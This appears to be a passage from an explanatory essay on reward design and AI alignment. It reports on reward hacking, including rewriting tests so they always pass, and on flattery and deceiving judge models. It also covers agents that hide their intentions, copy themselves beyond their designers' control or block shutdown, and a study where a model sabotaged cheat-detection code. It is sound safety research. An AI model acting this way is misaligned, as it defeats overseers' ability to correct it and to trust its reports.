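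Either rule limits only the quantity it measures. An agent with a setpoint for food but an unlimited reward for points can still pursue points without end. It can also keep exactly 100 units in its store and build up reserves elsewhere, in case something happens to the store.

The reserves come from uncertainty about the future. Suppose the agent has reached its setpoint, but each day it has a 1% chance of losing 100 units of reward. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 per day. If each precaution halves the remaining risk, the first reduces the expected loss by 0.5 per day, the second by 0.25, and the tenth by about 0.001. The benefit keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by adding precautions always has a reason to add another.

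The agent will stop adding precautions when the next one would reduce its reward by more than it saves. If each precaution reduces the reward by 0.1 per day, the first three are worthwhile because they save 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but the fourth saves only 0.0625. If the precautions use land or electricity that the agent's reward does not count, however, this calculation gives it no reason to conserve them.

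A designer could also make small risks acceptable. The agent might act only when the chance of a loss exceeds 1% a day, rather than reducing that chance as far as possible. Allowing the amount of food to vary between 90 and 110 would not be enough, because an agent that maximised its chance of staying within that range would still gain from every additional precaution.

How far ahead an agent looks also matters. The agents in Dulberg's grid world gave so little weight to rewards ten steps away that they had almost no reason to guard against distant losses. An agent that could plan years ahead would have much more reason to do so, even with the same setpoint.

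Finally, an agent may not follow the reward its designer gave it. If it is always short of food during training, "more food is better" fits all its experience, and it may keep collecting food when it first has enough. The single network in Dulberg's experiment began with every variable far below its setpoint and overshot before it settled, possibly for the same reason. Training would need to include periods of both shortage and plenty, so that the agent experiences the lower reward that comes from having too much.

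## Would built-in drives make capable AI agents safer?

A robust agent keeps pursuing its aim effectively when its surroundings change. Whether that aim is the one its designers intended is a separate question, which AI researchers call alignment. If a cleaning robot has learned to sweep dust under the carpet, a more robust version will do the same in an unfamiliar house or on a low battery. Drives that help an agent look after itself don't correct a bad aim, and they may make the agent harder to stop.

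### How an agent acquires the wrong aim

Reward hacking begins with a reward that favours behaviour the designer did not want. In the video game *Coast Runners*, designers wanted a boat to follow the race course, but it scored more points by spinning in circles while on fire. Byrnes (2025) gives this example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, along with that of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The program can get the points by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

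Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. The agent learns a goal that matched the reward during training, then keeps pursuing it in a situation where the two differ. This can happen in an actor–critic agent because it has to judge a plan before receiving any reward for it. It therefore relies on the critic's learned values, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried.

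Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people, such as those who avoid addictive drugs. Suppose taking a drug would produce a reward signal of 10, but a person who values their health and work assigns the plan a value of −5. They never take the drug, so the reward never changes their estimate. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function. This is good for the person, but an engineer who had written that reward function would have an agent that avoided what it was meant to seek and tampered with its own training.

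The agent corrects ordinary mistakes of this kind by trying the plan and learning from the result. Byrnes worries about plans that leave no chance for correction, such as an agent copying itself to a computer its designers do not control.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. In the passage Byrnes quotes, they suggest basing the agents' rewards on things that can be measured in the world, such as exam results, profits or heart rate. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit each user's goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination.

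Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way, but expects the proposed rewards to produce dangerous agents. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A powerful enough agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Asking users whether they are satisfied gives the agent another measurement to exploit, since it could pressure them into saying yes. Byrnes also argues that changing how the rewards are combined cannot help if every available combination has this flaw.

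In a podcast, Silver said that a system that understood people's distress would change course long before it covered the world in paperclips, the standard example of a harmless goal taken too far. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could suppress the signs without relieving the distress.

Engineers deal with reward hacking by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and retraining the agent. Byrnes accepts that this works today and expects it to work for some time, but he thinks it will fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate these corrections. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to interfere could hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it.

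Another possible defence is that a young agent would be too weak to force anyone to approve of it, so honest feedback could shape its values before it became powerful. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes answers a similar idea by arguing that an agent that never stops learning will eventually settle into whatever suits its reward and the real world, much as children often drop their parents' rules after they move away. But he grants that early values could last if the agent acted quickly to make them permanent, so early training might matter more for an AI than for a child.

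Designers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have less reason to seize power, but it would lose the ability to make long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from it.

The agents in this dispute do not exist yet, so Byrnes argues from the behaviour of much weaker reinforcement learners and from reasoning about what a better planner would do. His argument is convincing as a criticism of the proposal, because a capable agent could exploit any reward in it, but less convincing as a forecast, because engineers may find something better before such agents are built.

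### What human kindness shows

Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, mainly because kind people exist. In his theory of the brain, people also learn from an innate reward function, which leads most of them to care about others. Some reward functions must therefore be able to produce kindness in a capable learner.

An agent would not learn kindness just by watching people. Suppose it sees a man queue up and get ice cream. It learns what he wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether he gets any. Most people have such reasons because they find it rewarding to fit in and to see their friends happy. According to Byrnes, more than 95% of people have innate social drives of this kind.

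Byrnes thinks that a kind AI would need both suitable drives and suitable experience. A good upbringing would not replace the drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with violent results, and some human sociopaths also come from loving families. Upbringing still matters even with the right drives, as the harm done to children in neglectful orphanages shows.

The hard part is writing the drives as code. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an agent punished whenever someone catches it lying would learn only that getting caught is bad. Human social drives seem to avoid some of this problem because they respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions, so someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. Copying this would require a reward function that responds to the agent's thoughts, and Byrnes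 says nobody yet knows how to write one that would reliably make a powerful agent kind. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), he opposes building general AI from reward learning and search until someone has a much better plan.

Even if human drives produce kindness, they would not necessarily make an AI safe. People with normal social drives have fought wars and kept slaves. Human kindness also developed among people of roughly equal strength, who could punish one another.

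### Social instincts or controlled aims

*Two paths forward* describes two ways to give a brain-like AI good motives. Designers could build the AI to pursue a specific aim, such as inventing a better solar cell without harmful side effects. Byrnes calls this "controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Or they could work out which innate drives make people compassionate, edit them, and build them into the AI. They would not know exactly which goals this "social-instinct AGI" would end up with, so their confidence in it would come from understanding how its motives developed.

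Byrnes originally recommended working on both controlled AGI and AGI with human-like social drives, since researchers could combine the two approaches and did not know whether either was possible. People are at least a partial example of the second approach, while nature contains no example of the first. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he is much more pessimistic about controlled AGI and focuses on two social drives.

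Byrnes calls one of these drives Sympathy Reward. It gives a person a positive reward signal when they think a friend is happy and a negative one when they think a friend is suffering. On its own, this drive would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might maximise happiness by keeping everyone on heroin. The other drive, Approval Reward, responds to what a person's friends and the people they admire think of them. Byrnes believes it leads people to take pride in being honest and helpful and to respect what others want, which would discourage the AI from drugging them. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

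An AI with these drives could still care about the wrong things. Humans seem to recognise one another partly through innate responses to faces, voices and touch, and extend sympathy from there. An AI might extend sympathy too narrowly and care no more about people than humans do about bacteria, or too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Editing the drives could have side effects, and an AI could differ from people in other important ways, such as having no human body or childhood. Byrnes therefore doubts that its designers could assume it would behave like a person.

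The most serious objection is that Approval Reward may work only among equals. People tempted to lie often imagine being caught. An AI far more capable than anyone around it might know it would never be caught, or might get the approval it wanted by altering people's brains. Byrnes replies that approval also creates motives that do not depend on real observers. For example, some people try to live up to how a fictional character would see them, and they could gain nothing by manipulating a character who does not exist. But he also considers whether this kind of pride might fade without occasional contact with people who can object, and says he went back and forth on the problem for a long time.

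### Does a learner want its reward?

In Byrnes's account, the reward function strongly influences what an agent ends up wanting. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory describes a looser connection. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, and over time this produces many motives, or "shards", each active in particular situations. The agent does not have to want reward itself.

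A baby drinks some juice and finds it rewarding, which strengthens a simple tendency to grab juice that is in front of her. Later, when she knows there is juice behind her, she happens to turn round, sees it and drinks it. This reward strengthens turning round when she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, she has a motive to get juice that draws on what she knows and influences her plans. She has also developed other motives, perhaps one for being near friendly adults, and she acts on a plan only if it satisfies several of them well enough. She wants juice and company, but she need not have any concept of a reward signal.

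If this is right, a designer might not need a reward that is impossible to exploit. It could be enough for training to give the agent a lasting motive to care about people before it discovers the exploits, just as a person who values their family may refuse a drug. But the designer would have to know which motives training had produced and which would guide the agent's behavior in a new situation.

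Critics of shard theory say it does not explain the most important step, which is how simple tendencies, such as grabbing nearby juice, become motives that bargain with one another almost like rational agents. Turner has acknowledged a substantial gap here, while pointing out that the theory is about how intelligence grows from interacting tendencies, not just that agents have many of them. He later reported signs of several situation-dependent motives in a small network that had learned to solve mazes. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes finds shard theory an unsatisfying explanation of why people are not ruthless and offers Approval Reward instead.

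The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated a related question, whether a capable agent would learn to pursue reward for its own sake. Ngo thought this unlikely early in training. An agent can observe text or video while it works, but usually not its reward, so reward should be harder to learn as a goal than something it can observe. By analogy, people find it easier to care about their children than about their genes. Christiano replied that training selects agents for getting reward, so an agent that understands this and acts on it should do well. For instance, when human graders make mistakes, an agent that cares about its grade will outscore one that cares only about the task.

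Christiano also thought that people are weak evidence about what trained agents would care about. People care about many things besides their reward signals, but evolution shaped their brains to pursue things in the outside world and gave them much more than reward learning. So people might care about the world even if most reward learners cared only about reward.

People care about things other than reward, and Bayes' rule shows how strongly this counts against the hypothesis that reward learners usually come to want reward. Suppose the hypothesis starts at even odds, and that people would certainly care about other things if it were false. Let p be the probability that they would care about other things even if it were true. The observation then multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by 1/p. Christiano suggested that p might be 0.8 or higher, which raises those odds to at most 1.25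 to 1, a 56% probability that the hypothesis is false. A defender of Ngo's view put p at about 0.2, which gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. The evidence in earlier sections favours a high p, since animals' inborn responses, habits and other kinds of learning make them poor examples of pure reward learners.

How engineers try to make an agent safe would depend on whether it wants reward or something else. If it wants reward, they have to protect the reward from tampering. Otherwise, they have to find out what it wants. The agent could be harmful in either case. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AI systems could learn to deceive people to get higher reward and could also acquire goals that extend well beyond their training.

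### Several explicit objectives

Another way to restrain an agent is to give it separate objectives for its task, safety, the law and so on. To illustrate how much a simple reward can teach, Silver and his colleagues described an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, understand the tides and eventually run a company. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were struck by how similar this agent was to the one in the paperclip example.

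They propose that the agent should learn how each action affects each objective, and combine these effects only when it chooses an action. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that driving fast delivers 50 parcels a day with four near-collisions, driving moderately delivers 40 with one, and driving slowly delivers 25 with none. If its rule is to deliver as many parcels as possible with no more than one near-collision a day, it drives moderately. If a new law forbids near-collisions, it can switch to driving slowly immediately, whereas a robot that had learned only a combined score would have to learn a new one. The first robot can also explain its choice, for example by reporting how many parcels it gave up to avoid near-collisions.

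A single reward can also combine several objectives, but a weighted sum can miss the best compromise, as in the example of food and water. Vamplew and colleagues add that more complicated formulas cause other problems. For instance, if a designer rewarded the robot only when its near-collisions stayed below a limit for the whole day, the robot would get no reward signal until the evening and would learn slowly. In their experiments on avoiding side effects, they sometimes found it much harder to tune an agent with one objective to behave safely than one with several. However, separate objectives need more computation, and engineers have less experience with them.

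One commenter made the more basic objection that splitting a reward into several channels does not give the agent any more information about human values. Vamplew and colleagues replied that designers would find it easier to specify each value separately, and could include several ethical systems and look for compromises between them. This should help with values that people can name and measure. But the robot might still lower its count of near-collisions by covering the sensor that records them, and a separate channel for safety would not prevent that.

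### How language-model agents fit

Companies build today's most capable agents by first training a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote, rather than by reward learning alone. The model then produces text by making the same kind of prediction, so it tends to behave like the people in its data. Byrnes thinks this explains why such models usually seem fairly kind.

Developers then train the model further towards the behaviour they want, often using written principles. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its principles around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. Developers also use reinforcement learning, with rewards that may come from people, automatic tests or another language model acting as a judge.

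Each kind of training seems to have its own typical failures. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes classifies them roughly as follows.

| What the model learns from | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o praised users excessively |
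| Automatic tests | Passing the test by any means | Models cheated aggressively on assigned tasks |
| Approval from another model | Tricking the judge | Models made poor work look successful |

This classification is based on well-known incidents and user reports, not on experiments that changed one kind of training at a time. As one reader noted, it does not explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than other models of its time. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a learner's faults depend on what it learns from.

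The dispositions a model gets from text resemble innate ones in that they are in place before reinforcement learning starts and provide the behaviour that reward selects from, as clawing and biting did for Thorndike's cats. Written principles resemble innate goals more closely when a judge uses them to score the model's answers, because they are then a standard that the model did not learn from reward.

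The comparison fails because an animal's innate drives keep producing reward signals throughout its life, while the kindness a model learns from text is more like a set of good starting values. Further training can weaken those values if unkind behaviour earns more reward. The principles produce no reward unless someone trains the model on them. A language model also gets its early dispositions by copying what people write, and neither evolution nor reward learning works by copying.

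An experiment at Anthropic shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's dispositions well beyond the training task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. Training it on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

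Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so it cannot alone explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and the instruction broke that association. The model's earlier learning therefore affected what it learned from the reward, much as inborn biases affect what animals learn, but in this case the earlier learning contributed to the harm.

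Language models can now follow instructions about values reasonably well, though imperfectly. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) notes that much of the early writing on AI risk assumed nobody could convey human values to a computer. This progress also weakens one of Byrnes's replies to Silver and Sutton, that a reward function has to be source code and not ordinary language, because a judge model can apply a rule written in English and usually grasp what it means. The judge must still be able to tell when the agent is deceiving it, and Byrnes expects judges to do worst on the hardest tasks.

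In early 2025, Byrnes also expected companies to fix the dishonesty of reasoning models soon and without new ideas. That was too optimistic, since his 2026 classification includes cheating incidents at several organisations. In February 2026, he argued that language models got almost all their abilities from imitation and could never go far beyond human data. By August, he was describing models that heavy reinforcement learning had made more capable, which fits poorly with his claim about imitation.

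Byrnes thought the language models of the time were limited in the progress they could make over very long periods. In his view, many of them sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years could not build new sciences without help. But his safety argument does not depend on this limit, because he expects language models to become ruthless too if reward replaces imitation as the main source of their abilities. That part of his argument has become more relevant to present systems as the use of reinforcement learning has grown.

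### A drive for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually rely on surrounding software to decide when to start, retry or stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes handing some of these decisions to an internal drive called an artificial id, after Freud's term for the part of the mind that contains basic urges. A language model would work out how to do things, while the artificial id would influence whether the agent continued, stopped or did something else. The drive would carry over between tasks and keep adapting. Fixed controls outside the drive would limit what the agent was allowed to do and which information could change it.

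Shkolnikov experimented on a simulated organism in a virtual dish and did not build this agent. The organism's controller had at most twenty adjustable numbers and no language model. Each controller operated the body until a timer expired, and the timer counted down twenty times more slowly near food. A slightly altered copy of a surviving controller then took over the same body. Controllers that stayed near food therefore lasted longer and had more chances to be copied, although none received a reward signal.

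In one version, a rough guidance signal brought the body close to the food. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to learn to steer by their sensors, but they evolved a constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area. When the guidance became unreliable, a constant push no longer worked well enough, and controllers evolved to use their sensors. They kept the body near food 68%, 74% and 86% of the time in three runs, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push.

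Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change fell below 1%, while those that kept evolving recovered to more than 40.5% in all three runs. This shows that selection can replace a response that has stopped working, but not that a drive can guide a learner, because individual controllers did not learn or judge outcomes. Their responses had evolved, and the simulation's rules set the standard for success.

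The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that an artificial id would make a language-model agent safer. Selection favoured the backward push, which the designer had not intended, even though a better strategy using the sensors was available. This is a small example of the opposite problem. Shkolnikov also notes that if breaking a safety rule helped a behaviour persist, continued adaptation could favour breaking it. Shkolnikov proposes keeping strict limits outside the part that adapts, but the experiment included no such limits.
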